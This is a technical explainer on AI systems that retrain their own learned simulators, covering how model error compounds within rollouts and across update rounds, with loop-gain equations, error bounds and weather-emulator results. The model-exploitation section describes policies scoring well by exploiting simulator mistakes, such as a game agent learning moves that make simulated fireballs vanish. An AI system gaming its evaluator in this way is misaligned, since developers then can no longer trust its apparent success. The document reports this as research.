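# AI systems that update their own simulators: how model error feeds back, when it compounds, and how it can be detected

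## How an AI system comes to update its own simulator

Some AI systems contain a learned model of their surroundings, which predicts the next state from the current state and a proposed action. Researchers call it a world model, or a simulator when the system runs it step by step to generate artificial experience. Unlike a conventional physics engine, in which engineers write the laws of motion by hand, a learned simulator picks up regularities from recordings. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) defines world models by their function and does not restrict their form. The prediction may be a video frame, the positions of some objects, or a compact list of numbers that people cannot interpret, as long as it can be used to make decisions.

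AI systems learn in simulators mostly for practical reasons. *Quo Vadis, World Modeling?* (2026), a survey of simulators for agents that keep improving, lists the problems with learning only from real trials: robots wear out and collide with things, a web agent can delete or send something irreversibly, and laboratories have too few machines to run many trials at once. A simulator avoids most of these problems but introduces model error, the difference between what it predicts and what really happens.

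Some systems also retrain their simulator while they use it. The system uses the simulator to choose actions or to practise, acts in the world, and then trains the simulator on the resulting data. An error in the simulator can therefore change how the system acts, which changes the data it records and, in turn, the next version of the simulator. Such errors sometimes die out and sometimes grow.

### A robot arm that practises in video

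*VLAW* (Guo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives a clear example. A Franka Panda arm with a gripper works at a table, filmed by two external cameras and a third on its wrist. Its five tasks are stacking one coloured block on another, opening the cover of a book, wiping pen marks off a whiteboard with a tissue, scooping snacks into a bowl, and drawing a complete circle. Conventional physics engines handle such tasks badly because tissue bends and the arm is touching something most of the time.

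Two networks matter here. The policy is the rule by which the system chooses its actions; in this case it is a large network that turns camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. The simulator is a video model, Ctrl-World, that takes the current images and a short run of arm movements and generates the video that ought to follow. Connect the two and the arm can stay switched off. The policy picks a movement, the simulator generates the next images, the policy picks another movement from those images, and so on for as long as 20 seconds. Such a sequence of steps is a rollout, and the word also covers the real thing, when the policy drives the actual arm. With π for the policy, M for the simulator and a hat over anything imagined, each step of an imagined rollout is

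a(t) = π(ŝ(t)),  ŝ(t+1) = M(ŝ(t), a(t)),

where both π and M in practice draw at random from a range of likely answers. Only the opening state comes from the world. After that, M works from its own output.

Guo and colleagues started from a simulator that had learned mainly from demonstrations in which a person guides the robot arm and usually succeeds, so its training data contained few failures. They trained it further on expert demonstrations of the five tasks, then replayed recorded arm movements in it. The simulator showed success in 11 of 20 physical interactions that had failed on the real table. A policy trained in this simulator would be rewarded for some actions that fail in reality.

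Their remedy was to retrain the simulator on what happened on the table. One pass of acting, collecting data and retraining is an update round, and it has four steps:

1. Act. The current policy drives the real arm through 50 attempts at each kind of job.
2. Record. The cameras store every attempt, and the researchers mark it as a success or a failure when they reset the table. The new attempts join those from earlier rounds.
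3. Retrain the simulator. Ctrl-World trains on the accumulated attempts, failures included. The researchers mix in the large robot dataset on which it first learned, so that it does not fit itself too closely to a few hundred recordings.
4. Retrain the policy inside the simulator. The policy makes 500 imagined attempts per job. A separate network, which the researchers had tuned on their own success marks, scores the videos and discards apparent failures. The policy then trains on the imagined successes together with the real ones.

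Then the arm goes back to work with the new policy. Guo and colleagues ran two rounds.

The policy learns largely from synthetic (model-generated) data, with ten imagined attempts for every real one. The simulator trains only on recordings of real arms. This separation matters because models that train repeatedly on their own output can lose rare cases and then become less accurate, a failure that researchers call model collapse. The order of the steps matters less. In *WorldSample* (2026), another loop with a real robot, the simulator generates imagined attempts while the robot is still collecting real ones.

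### Where the loop came from, and who uses it

The idea dates back to at least 1990, when Sutton's *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming* described Dyna, a family of programs that alternate between the world and a learned model of it. In each cycle, the program first chooses whether to take a real or a hypothetical step. It then picks an action and gets the result from the world if the step is real, or from the model if it is hypothetical. It updates its policy after every step, but updates the model only after real ones.

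Sutton tried this on a maze of 6 by 9 cells, small enough for the simulator to be a table. With 100 hypothetical steps for every real one, the program generally found the shortest route by its fourth trip from start to goal. A version with no hypothetical steps improved far more slowly, and halfway through its second trip it had learned only the last move before the goal. Sutton already acknowledged that the learned models would be incomplete and sometimes wrong, and considered it a finding that planning worked anyway. However, a program can visit every state in a maze this small and check every entry in the table, while a robot can't do the same in a kitchen.

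Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *World Models*, applied the idea to neural networks that learn from raw images. They recorded 10,000 rollouts of random play in a scenario from the video game Doom, in which the player must dodge fireballs, and trained a simulator on the recordings. A policy trained only inside this simulator survived about 1,100 time steps in the real game, above the 750 that count as solving it. They also described an iterative version, in which the system plays, stores what happened, retrains the simulator, retrains the policy inside it, and plays again. They did not test this version because their games were simple enough for one pass to suffice.

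Learned simulators were in commercial use by 2026. Waymo (2026), the robotaxi company, generates camera and laser-scanner data for events its cars almost never meet, such as a tornado or an elephant in the road. It also replays recorded drives with a different decision to see what would have happened. It reports billions of virtual miles, compared with nearly 200 million on real roads. *Practice Makes Precise* (Docca, 2026), an announcement from the chip maker NVIDIA, reports that Foxconn is using a robot model built on NVIDIA's world models in server manufacturing and that Siemens is evaluating the model. Other groups use simulators for evaluation. *RoboWorld* (2026), for example, scores robot policies without physical trials. *Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang et al., 2026) surveys similar models of web pages, software, groups of people, and laboratory experiments.

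In most of these cases, the AI system uses a simulator but does not update it. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a cycle in which software flags poor driving on real roads, engineers' tools generate better alternatives, the driving software trains on them, the simulator tests the result, and a safety review determines whether it is released. Each pass changes the driving software, but Waymo mentions no retraining of the simulator as part of the cycle. Chu and colleagues reserve the top level of their classification, the "evolver", for systems that revise their own model when its predictions fail, and find that such revision has so far appeared only in scattered forms.

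Developers still have a good reason to let a system update its own simulator. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) explains, in its account of a robot system named World-VLA-Loop, that a fixed simulator fails most often on states that a changed policy visits. As the policy improves, it moves further from the data used to train the simulator. If the developer doesn't retrain the simulator, its old errors therefore remain, and the system runs into them more often.

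### Three scales on which error can grow

People use "compounding error" for at least three different processes, which run at different speeds and call for different cures.

Within a single rollout, error grows from step to step. Suppose the video model places a block two millimetres too far left. Its next prediction starts from the misplaced block, the policy reaches for the wrong spot, and by the end of 20 seconds the imagined table may bear little resemblance to any real one. Neither network is trained during the rollout, and the next rollout starts from a real image, so the error does not carry over.

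Error also grows as a policy trains against a fixed simulator. Training reinforces actions that score well, and an action can score well because the simulator is wrong about it. In Ha and Schmidhuber's early runs, the policy found a way of moving that kept the simulated monsters from firing, and when a fireball did begin to form, the right movement made it vanish. These tricks don't work in the real game. Relying on a simulator's mistakes to score well in it is called model exploitation. The policy encounters more error because it moves into situations where the simulator's predictions were already bad.

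The simulator itself changes with each round of updates. A mistake in one version shapes the policy, the policy determines which attempts the cameras record, and those recordings train the next version. The error remains after the rollout and the training run end because it is in the stored data and the weights, so starting from a fresh image does not remove it.

The three can make one another worse. Long rollouts give training more error to exploit, and a policy that has exploited its simulator will behave oddly on the real table and record odd data. But a system can be sound on one scale and unsound on another. A video model with excellent 20-second rollouts may still get slightly worse every month. A model whose predictions become unreliable after two seconds may improve steadily from round to round, provided somebody keeps retraining it on real outcomes and its users keep the rollouts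 short.

### A changed world and a moved simulator

Drift is a gradual departure of the simulator from the world, and either party can do the departing.

The world can change after a simulator is trained, as when the gripper's pads wear smooth or somebody knocks a camera. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) argues that a model trained once and never updated will therefore always struggle with physical systems. Sutton tested two kinds of change in his mazes. In one, he let his programs learn a short route for 1,000 time steps, then blocked it and opened a longer one. Two of the three programs found the new route after about 800 further steps, while the third received almost no reward for the remaining 2,000. In the other, he left the old route open and added a shortcut. Only the program that gave a bonus reward for actions it had not tried in a long time found the shortcut.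 The other two kept to the old route, where their simulators were still accurate.

Sometimes an update changes the simulator's predictions even though the world has not changed. For example, if after a few rounds the arm's policy always picks up the scoop from the left, the new recordings will show little else. Retraining on them makes the simulator more accurate for grasps from the left but less accurate for other grasps, because the network has limited capacity and few new examples of those grasps.

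A change in the world and a bad update to the simulator can look identical from inside the system, because both increase the prediction residual (the observed outcome minus the outcome predicted beforehand). A saved copy of the old simulator helps to tell them apart. If the old copy predicted comparable recordings well last month but does badly on today's, the world has probably changed. If the old copy still predicts today's recordings well and the new version does not, the update is at fault. The comparison requires recordings of similar situations from both months, which a policy whose behavior is changing will not produce unless somebody arranges for it.

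Mistaking one cause for the other matters because they need opposite remedies. A changed world calls for retraining on new data and giving old data less weight, while a bad update calls for restoring the old version or giving the old data more weight. An operator who sees the residuals rise and retrains without checking the cause will correct the simulator's error about the worn gripper but make the left-handed simulator worse.

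### The loop gain

A one-line equation captures most of what can happen over successive rounds. Let e(k) be the model error after round k, measured in the same way every time. Then

e(k+1) = g e(k) + n.

The loop gain, g, is the factor by which one update round multiplies the error it inherits. Each round also adds new error, n, from too few recordings, imperfect training, or changes in the world since the last round. If g is below one, the error settles at n/(1 − g), whatever its starting value. If g equals one, each round's new error persists and the total grows linearly. If g is above one, each round amplifies the inherited error and the total grows exponentially.

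Take a simulator that starts with no error at all, and let each round add 0.01.

| Update rounds | g = 0.9 | g = 1 | g = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.019 | 0.020 | 0.021 |
| 10 | 0.065 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| 50 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 11.6 |

Each round adds the same small amount of new error to all three systems. After two rounds, the systems are almost impossible to tell apart. After fifty, one system's error has levelled off, another's has grown to fifty times the error of a single round, and the third system is useless.

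Halving n halves every figure in the table but does not change the shape of each column. Better cameras and cleaner training therefore delay the growth of error in a loop with a gain of 1.1, but they do not make the loop stable. Over fifty rounds, a gain of 0.9 reduces an initial error to about half a percent of its size, while a gain of 1.1 multiplies it by 117. A gain below one is not necessarily safe, however. At 0.99, the error eventually settles at 1.0, and after fifty rounds it has reached 0.39 and is still climbing.

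The equation is only approximate. If e is the share of grasps that the simulator gets wrong, it cannot exceed 1, let alone reach 11.6, so simple multiplication works only while errors are small. The gain g can also change from round to round, because it depends on how much real data each round adds and how heavily the policy relies on the simulator. An inherited error is therefore scaled by the product of the gains, so a round at 1.2 followed by one at 0.8 leaves it at 0.96 of its original size.

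A single error e can also hide differences between situations. The arm's simulator may get better at blocks every month while getting worse at tissues, and an average dominated by blocks will show steady progress. To track these differences, we can replace e with a list of errors, one for each kind of situation, and g with a matrix of how each error feeds into the others. Every error then settles if all the matrix's eigenvalues are smaller than one in absolute value.

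### The argument for compounding, premise by premise

It is easy to conclude from all this that a system which retrains its own simulator must slowly lose touch with the world. The conclusion needs five premises:

1. The simulator is wrong somewhere.
2. The system relies on the simulator there.
3. The data that come back carry the error.
4. Nothing independent corrects it.
5. The loop gain is at least one.

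The simulator is almost certainly wrong somewhere. In *Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained six robot simulators on expert demonstrations, then gave them actions that no expert had demonstrated. They compared the generated videos with what a physics engine produced for the same actions. The mismatch in the gripper's path grew by the equivalent of 1.0 to 3.5 centimetres in all six. Training on a wider range of actions improved every model but did not eliminate the errors. For Ctrl-World, the simulator in the table-top example, the average mismatch over all the test actions fell from 2.7 to 2.1 centimetres. A physics engine is a stand-in for reality, so the exact sizes may differ on a real table, but the direction of these changes is very likely the same.

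Reliance varies more. An error about objects behind the robot does no harm if the policy never turns the robot round. Developers can limit reliance by starting every imagined attempt from a real image, as Guo and colleagues do. But training tends to increase it, because training leads the policy into new situations and rewards it for exploiting any simulator errors there that make it look more successful than it is.

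In the table-top loop, the simulator's errors can reach its next training set only through the policy, which determines what the arm attempts and therefore which events the cameras record. If the scoop slips, the cameras record a slip, whatever the simulator predicted. Other designs feed errors back much more directly. A system that adds its own generated videos to the simulator's training data, or labels real recordings with its own predictions, copies its errors into that data. A prediction can also change the outcome, as when a bank refuses a loan because a model forecast default, and then even an accurate record reflects the model's influence.

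Independent correction comes from a source of information whose mistakes do not follow the simulator's, such as a camera on the real table, a person who marks failures, or an audit set, which is a fixed collection of real cases that developers never train on and use to compare every version. In the table-top loop, after training on the arm's own attempts, the simulator showed a false success in 1 of the 20 failed interactions, down from 11, though it missed 4 of the 30 real successes, up from 2. Fifty clips are a small sample, but the drop in false successes is large enough to be hard to attribute to chance. The correction applied only to the kinds of event that the arm had attempted.

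Whether a persistent error grows depends on the gain, which is the share of the error that each round passes on to the next. Even if the policy relies on the simulator's mistake and the data carry it back with no outside check, the error will level off if each round passes on only nine-tenths of it. This can happen when new data are added to a large stock of sound older data. Conversely, an outside check may exist but be too weak to bring the gain below one.

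Measuring the gain is simple in principle. If n is constant, subtracting one round's equation from the next gives

g = (e(2) − e(1)) / (e(1) − e(0)),

so three measurements on the same audit set suffice. In the worked example those differences are 0.010 in the first round and 0.009, 0.010 or 0.011 in the second. A measurement error of one thousandth is enough to confuse a loop that settles with one that explodes, and two rounds, the length of the table-top experiment, yield a single estimate with no indication of how noisy it is.

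## How error grows within a single simulated run

A simulator can predict the next step as well as its design allows and still be useless for planning. *Self-Correcting Models for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Talvitie, 2016) shows this with Shooter, a small video game in which a spaceship fires at three targets. Each target has a white bullseye that slides back and forth across it. The simulator predicts every pixel of the next image from the current image alone. The current image is enough to predict everything except the bullseyes, because a still image of a centred bullseye doesn't show which way it is moving.

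The simulator starts from a real image and gets a few pixels wrong in its first prediction. It then uses that flawed image as the input for the next prediction. The real game never produces such an image, so the training data contained nothing like it, and the next prediction is worse. After a few steps, the simulator predicts that the targets themselves will vanish, so a planner that relies on it finds no benefit in shooting. Yet this simulator had the lowest one-step error possible for its type. Talvitie compares it with another simulator that makes the same errors on real images. Tests of one-step accuracy on real images cannot distinguish the two, but the second simulator's rollouts remain usable because it makes sensible predictions from flawed images.

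### A bound on the error after many steps

Let d(t) be the distance between the imagined state ŝ(t) and the real state s(t) when the simulator M and the world go through the same actions. The simulator's prediction from the real state, M(s(t), a(t)), lies between the two next states, so the triangle inequality gives

d(t+1) ≤ |M(ŝ(t), a(t)) − M(s(t), a(t))| + |M(s(t), a(t)) − s(t+1)|.

The last term is the one-step error, which is at most some number ε. The other term measures how the simulator treats a difference that already exists. Let L be the largest factor by which one step can multiply the distance between two states. Mathematicians call it the Lipschitz constant; "stretch factor" is more descriptive. Then

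d(t+1) ≤ L d(t) + ε.

This has the same form as the loop-gain equation, except that it counts steps of one run instead of update rounds. A run that starts from a real state has d(0) = 0, so the error is at most ε after one step, ε(1 + L) after two, and after T steps

d(T) ≤ ε(1 + L + L² + … + L^(T−1)).

*ATLAS* (2026), a paper on planning with learned simulators, proves the bound in this form. The sum equals T when L = 1 and (L^T − 1)/(L − 1) otherwise.

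A marble rolling in a bowl has a stretch factor below one, because marbles released from slightly different places end up together at the bottom. A pencil balanced on its tip has a factor above one. If the one-step error is a millimetre and the factor is 0.8, the error never exceeds 5 millimetres, however long the run. With a factor of 1.2, the bound grows to 19 centimetres after 20 steps and more than 7 metres after 40, which is too loose to be useful for predicting the position of a block on a table.

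*Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Asadi, Misra and Littman, 2018) proves a version for worlds that involve chance. It measures the gap between two probability distributions by the Wasserstein distance, which is how far probability must be moved, on average, to turn one into the other. Here L can be the smaller of the simulator's and the world's stretch factors. To use the world's factor, the proof compares the simulator with what the world would do from the *imagined* state. The simulator must then be accurate to within ε in imagined states too, which ordinary training does nothing to ensure. In Shooter, a small stretch factor for the world would not help, because the simulator is inaccurate on the flawed images it produces.

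The bound is a worst case because it assumes that every step amplifies existing error by the maximum factor and that all new errors push in the same direction, whereas real errors often partly cancel.

Graph-structured simulators, which predict the state of a network, add another mechanism. The nodes might be software tools or agents, and the edges record which ones depend on each other. If the simulator predicts both, an error about a node can cause a wrong edge, and a wrong edge then passes the wrong information to other nodes. Song and Cai (2026), in *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models*, describe this with four factors. Let a and b be the factors by which node errors and edge errors carry over to themselves, and let p and q be the factors by which each feeds the other. The combined growth factor per step is

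½ [a + b + √((a − b)² + 4pq)],

which exceeds both a and b whenever p and q are positive. If a and b are 0.9 and p and q are 0.2, the combined factor is 1.1. Node errors and edge errors would each settle on their own, but together they can grow.

Song and Cai estimated these factors in 108 models trained on changing networks and found the coupling in all of them. When they held the edges fixed, the errors they injected died out. Such bounds can be very loose. For a fully connected network of 50 nodes with fixed edges, they estimated a growth factor of about 225 per step, but the typical prediction error did not grow between steps 4 and 32.

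### From wrong states to wrong values

A planner judges a policy mainly by its value, the total reward the policy will earn. Later rewards usually count for less, because a reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is below one. The sum 1 + γ + γ² + … equals 1/(1 − γ), which is called the effective horizon. At γ = 0.99, the planner looks about 100 steps ahead.

The simulation lemma limits how wrong a simulator can be about a policy's value. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, trace it to Kearns and Singh's work on exploration and state it for rewards between 0 and 1. For each state, add up the absolute differences between the true and predicted probabilities of every possible next state. This sum is the L1 norm of the error; let ε_T be an upper limit on it. Let ε_R be an upper limit on the error in the expected reward.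 Then for any policy and starting state, the true value V and the simulated value V̂ satisfy

|V − V̂| ≤ ε_R/(1 − γ) + γ ε_T/(2(1 − γ)²).

The transition error term contains the square of the horizon, 1/(1 − γ), because one wrong transition can affect all later rewards, which are worth up to 1/(1 − γ), and there are effectively 1/(1 − γ) steps at which one can occur. At each step, the simulator can send up to ε_T/2 of the probability to the wrong next state. The error is halved because the L1 norm counts misplaced probability twice, once where it is missing and once where it is added. A reward error affects only the step where it occurs, so its term contains a single factor of 1/(1 − γ).

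The lemma overstates the damage on long horizons because it counts the same probability as going astray again and again. A run can leave the correct path for the first time only once. Lobel and Parr instead track the probability that has not yet gone astray, which is at least (1 − ε_T/2)^t after t steps, and obtain

|V − V̂| ≤ 1/(1 − γ) − (1 − ε_R)/(1 − γ(1 − ε_T/2)).

They also show that this bound cannot be improved without further assumptions. In their example, the real world always stays in a state with a reward of 1 per step, while the simulator has probability ε_T/2 at each step of moving to a state with no reward and staying there. The error then equals the bound. The figures below are for a simulator that assigns 1% of the probability to the wrong next states at each step and whose rewards are exact.

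| Effective horizon (also the largest possible value) | Simulation lemma | Lobel and Parr's bound |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 99 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 9,990 | 909 |

The error in the simulated value therefore grows with the square of the horizon while the simulator's error per step is small compared with 1 − γ. This quadratic growth stops once the simulator is likely to make a mistake within the horizon, and by then the simulated value is nearly useless.

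Both bounds treat every wrong state as equally wrong, so a block a tenth of a millimetre out of place counts the same as a block on the floor. Asadi and colleagues' version takes distance into account. If the reward changes by at most K per unit of distance, the value error is at most γKε/((1 − γ)(1 − γL)). They state this bound for L below one half, which keeps the second bracket above one half, so the bound grows only in proportion to the effective horizon. When nearby states move closer together over time, long-range planning is much safer than the simulation lemma suggests.

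The lemma also assumes that the policy is fixed in advance. If the system instead picks the policy that looks best in the simulator, Lobel and Parr show that the real-world loss can be twice as large. The next section explains why such policies tend to exploit the simulator's errors.

### Training on the states a run will meet

Simulators usually learn to predict the next state from real histories. In a rollout, a simulator instead predicts from histories it generated itself. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias, and there are two rather different ways to reduce it.

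One approach is to collect better real data. *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2012) considers a helicopter simulator trained on an expert's flights. As with the robot arm, the simulator is least reliable where a new controller departs from the training data. In the paper's method, half of the new data comes from running the current controller and half from a fixed source such as expert flights. The simulator then trains on everything collected so far. This makes it more accurate wherever the controller actually goes, but real data can't include flawed images of the kind in Shooter, because they never occur in reality.

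Talvitie's method, hallucinated replay, trains the simulator on the flawed states it produces. It runs the simulator and the world side by side with the same actions, and trains the simulator to predict the world's next state from the simulator's imagined state. The simulator learns to move back towards the real states after a mistake, which in effect lowers its stretch factor in the states that rollouts reach. Talvitie proved that, for deterministic worlds and policies that ignore the current state, the error on this task limits the value error more tightly than ordinary one-step error does.

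The method can give the simulator wrong training targets when the world involves chance. Suppose a coin is flipped once and then stays put, and it lands heads in the world but tails in the simulator. The simulator correctly predicts that its coin will stay tails, but the training target is heads, so even a perfect simulator is penalized.

Self-forcing applies the same idea to video models. Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Self Forcing*, train a model that makes video in short chunks as follows:

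1. The model generates a chunk from random noise, using a text prompt and a memory of the chunks before it.
2. It adds the finished chunk to the memory.
3. It generates the next chunk from that memory, and continues to the end of the video.
4. Training scores the whole video, typically by comparing the model's output with that of a larger teacher model, and adjusts the model accordingly.

The score doesn't depend on matching one particular recording, so a video of heads and a video of tails are both acceptable, and the coin problem mostly disappears. *Connected Self Forcing* (2026) points out that, to keep the computation manageable, developers treat the memory as a fixed input and don't pass the training signal back into the chunks that produced it. The model therefore learns to cope with a flawed history when it generates each chunk, but not to generate earlier chunks that would give later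 ones a better history.

Robot simulators have a further problem, because they must also respond correctly to actions. Suppose a recorded action closes the gripper on a block, but in the generated history the block has moved two centimetres to the left. The gripper should miss, but the recording shows a successful grasp. Training on such pairs makes the simulator rely less on actions. *RoboWorld* compared training methods on a small robot-pushing dataset, using a similarity score on which 1 means identical to the real video. On frames beyond the training length, self-forcing scored 0.695, slightly worse than the 0.712 from ordinary training on real histories. RoboWorld's own method, Step Forcing, scored 0.737. Step Forcing has the model denoise its noisy context frames by only one step, so they stay close to the recording. Sometimes it skips that step and uses the noisy real frames.

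Other groups report gains from training robot simulators on their own output. *AR Forcing* (2026) applies this to robot navigation without changing the usual training objective. *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) uses reinforcement learning on generated rollouts and reports less visual drift and an 80% preference rate among human judges.

Removing the mismatch does not remove all drift. In *Trajectory Forcing*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) note that colours still shift and images still blur in models trained on their own output. Between the first and last five seconds of 30-second videos, image quality on a 100-point scale changed by 2.2 points for self-forcing, 1.4 for their own method, and about 0.6 for two methods trained specifically for long videos. These figures measure only how the videos look, not whether they show the right thing.

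### Shorter runs and longer steps

A system can also avoid long chains of predictions, most simply by starting many short rollouts from recorded real states. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives compounding error as the reason many practical methods do this. In the earlier example with a stretch factor of 1.2, one run of 40 steps had an error bound of more than 7 metres. Eight runs of five steps, each starting from a real state, use the same number of predictions, but each has an error bound of 7.4 millimetres. However, the simulator never predicts past the fifth step, so the system needs another estimate of later rewards, usually from a separate network with errors of its own.

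The best length for a simulated run depends on where it starts. A robot simulator may be reliable for 50 steps while the arm moves through empty space, but for only three once it touches a tissue. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019) trains a network to estimate how much error will build up from each state over a given number of steps, and uses that estimate to adjust the planning length.

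A simulator can also predict several steps ahead in one jump. *Combating the Compounding-Error Problem with a Multi-step Model* (2019) describes a simulator that takes a real state and a list of actions and predicts the state after the last action. The simulator never takes its own predictions as input, so the bound on value error is the sum of the errors of the separate jumps, with no powers of L. But long jumps are harder to learn, and the system must choose the whole list of actions before it sees any of their effects.

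A compromise is to keep feeding predictions back but take longer steps. Moving from 6-hour to 24-hour steps cuts the number of predictions to a quarter, so new error enters less often. Existing error still grows as much over one 24-hour step as over four 6-hour steps. Whether longer steps help therefore depends on how much more error each one adds.

### Two years of simulated weather

Weather models are a good test of how error grows because they run on their own output for thousands of steps and can be checked against decades of records. In *Can AI Weather Models Predict Beyond Two Weeks?*, Lehmann, Cheng and colleagues (2026) started nine AI models from the weather of 1 January 2021 and ran them for two years without correction. For a model with six-hour steps, that is 2,920 predictions in a row. They compared the results with ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather on which all nine had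 trained.

A model counted as blowing up once its highest or lowest value anywhere on Earth grew exponentially over a 30-day window. It counted as losing its seasons once its planet-sized patterns had been far outside the historical range for 45 days. The table gives the day of the earliest blow-up among up to nine variables and the day temperature near the ground lost its seasons.

| Model | First blow-up | Temperature loses its seasons |
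|---|---|---|
| Aurora | none | never |
| SFNO | none | never |
| DLESyM | none | never |
| Pangu | none | day 181 |
| GraphCast | day 274 | day 228 |
| GenCast | day 71 | day 96 |
| AIFS | day 16 | day 599 |
| FuXi | day 10 | day 185 |
| FourCastNet | day 8 | day 60 |

A simulated run can be stable but unrealistic. Pangu's weather settled into a single unchanging state, probably because the model receives no information about the date. Even Aurora and SFNO did not simulate high-altitude humidity well.

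In GraphCast and AIFS, the instability began with small-scale patterns that gained too much energy and then spread to larger scales. Lehmann and colleagues tested this by adding random noise to the starting weather, which is close to measuring the stretch factor directly. In GraphCast, the gap between the noisy and clean runs soon grew exponentially. In Aurora, SFNO and Pangu, it levelled off. When Aurora was started from a picture of a cat, it produced realistic weather within about 50 steps. DLESyM is an exception, since it amplified the noise quickly but never blew up.

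In the stable models, the gap between the two runs shrank as the model removed the noise, then grew as the runs developed different, equally plausible weather. A single stretch factor can't describe this, because these models dampen differences that don't look like weather and amplify those that do. Eventually the two runs differ about as much as the weather on the same date in two different years, so the forecast for a particular day is worthless, though the simulated climate is still useful.

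A fine grid alone doesn't make a model blow up. Most AI weather models use grids of about 25 kilometres, while climate models built to run for decades usually use about 100 kilometres or coarser. Aurora, SFNO and Pangu all use the finer grid, and none of them blew up. Lehmann and colleagues also trained four small versions of Aurora, with grid spacings of 0.25 or 1.5 degrees and steps of 6 or 24 hours, and none blew up in four years. Both versions with 24-hour steps kept the seasons in near-surface temperature throughout, while those with 6-hour steps lost them after 381 days on the fine grid and 244 on the coarse one. The fine grids did accumulate too much small-scale energy, and the version with the coarse grid and long steps had the most accurate seasons overall. Longer steps therefore seem to reduce slow drift, at least in Aurora's architecture. The experiment doesn't show whether a coarser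 grid would have kept GraphCast stable.

### Does rollout error always compound?

Climate emulators, which are AI models built for runs of years or decades, show that error does not have to multiply at every step. In *Benchmarking Atmospheric Circulation Variability in an AI Emulator*, Baxter, Pahlavan and colleagues (2025) ran an emulator called ACE2 from 37 starting dates in 1980 through to 2022. ACE2 was trained only to predict six hours ahead, but all 37 runs remained stable over roughly 60,000 steps each. If every step had multiplied an error by even 1.001, the error would have grown by a factor of more than 10^26 by the end of a run.

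NeuralGCM combines physical equations with a neural network. In an earlier test cited by Lehmann and colleagues, only 22 of 37 runs lasted 40 years. Baxter and colleagues used a version that holds the planet's average surface pressure fixed, and all 37 of their runs were stable. They attribute the stability to that constraint, which requires no extra training data.

However, both emulators receive observed sea temperatures and sea ice throughout the run, and ACE2 also receives incoming sunlight and carbon dioxide levels. The date has a similar effect on Aurora. When Lehmann and colleagues started it with January weather and a June date, it switched to June weather within days. Such inputs keep pulling a run back towards realistic conditions, and a robot simulator predicting the next 20 seconds of a kitchen table has no equivalent.

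The emulators also have errors that don't compound but only show up in long runs. High above the equator, the winds reverse direction in a cycle of about 28 months. None of the ACE2 runs reproduced a regular cycle, and in most NeuralGCM runs the wind got stuck blowing one way. Baxter and colleagues suggest that a process this slow barely changes in six hours, so getting it wrong adds almost nothing to the training loss.

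## Why optimising inside a simulator finds its mistakes

Training a policy inside a simulator can favour behaviours that score well only because the simulator is wrong, a problem called model exploitation. Forecasting with a weather emulator doesn't select for errors in this way, because the forecasts aren't optimised towards a goal. Ordinary rollout error can make a behaviour look better or worse than it is, and some of it cancels out. The errors behind model exploitation nearly all make the policy look better, because training selects behaviours with high simulated scores.

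### A hundred equally good actions

Suppose a planner chooses among 100 actions that are all worth exactly 0. The simulator estimates each value with an independent, normally distributed error that has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. These errors tend to cancel out across all the actions, but the planner takes the action with the highest estimate, which is the one with the largest error. That error is about 2.5 on average, so the planner overestimates the value of its chosen action by that much. Decision theorists call this the optimizer's curse. The average overestimate grows as the planner searches more actions, from about 1.5 with 10 actions to 3.9 with 10,000.

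The planner loses nothing here, since every action is equally good. If the true values vary too, also with a standard deviation of 1, the chosen action has an average estimate of 3.5 and an average true value of 1.8. On average, the best action has a true value of 2.5 and a random one 0. Searching in a flawed simulator is still far better than not searching, which is why developers tolerate exploitation.

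Uneven errors are more dangerous, because optimisation pulls the policy towards whatever is rarest in the simulator's training data. In the earlier example of 100 equally good actions, suppose that 90 are familiar, with errors of standard deviation 0.1, and 10 are rarely tried, with errors of standard deviation 3. The planner then picks one of the ten rare actions more than 99% of the time, and its choice looks about 4.6 better than it is.

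Ariq and Ahmad (2026), in *World Models Need Not Be Right to Rank Policies Right*, tested for the curse in two standard control tasks, using a physics engine in place of reality. They trained 45 policies per task, scored them in a learned simulator and picked the top scorer from random pools. In the walking task, the chosen policy fell short of the pool's best by an average of 0.047 on a normalised scale when the pool held 8 policies, and by 0.083 when it held 32. In the running task, the shortfall was tiny and shrank as the pool grew, because the simulator ranked the policies almost perfectly. The curse matters only when the simulator's errors are large compared with the real differences between candidates.

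They also trained ten policies per task for another 500 steps against the frozen simulator. Real returns fell by an average of 22 points in the running task, where the original policies had scored between 40 and 116, and 29 points in the walking task, where they had scored between 24 and 171. Predicted returns did not rise on average. Training against a frozen simulator can therefore make policies worse without producing the suspiciously high score that a developer might watch for.

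### What an update round corrects

A system that updates its simulator tests the planner's choice outside the simulator. In the earlier example of 100 equal actions with errors of standard deviation 1, the system tries the chosen action, observes that it is worth 0, and corrects the simulator. The next search then chooses the action with the second-largest error, which the simulator overrates by 2.1.

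| Actions corrected so far | Overestimate of the next choice | Average error over all 100 actions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 2.1 | −0.03 |
| 10 | 1.2 | −0.17 |
| 25 | 0.7 | −0.32 |
| 50 | 0 | −0.40 |

After ten corrections, the simulator underestimates slightly on average but still overestimates its next recommendation by 1.2. A test on randomly chosen actions would miss this overestimate. By round 50, the remaining errors are all underestimates, and the system does not correct them because the planner never picks the actions they affect.

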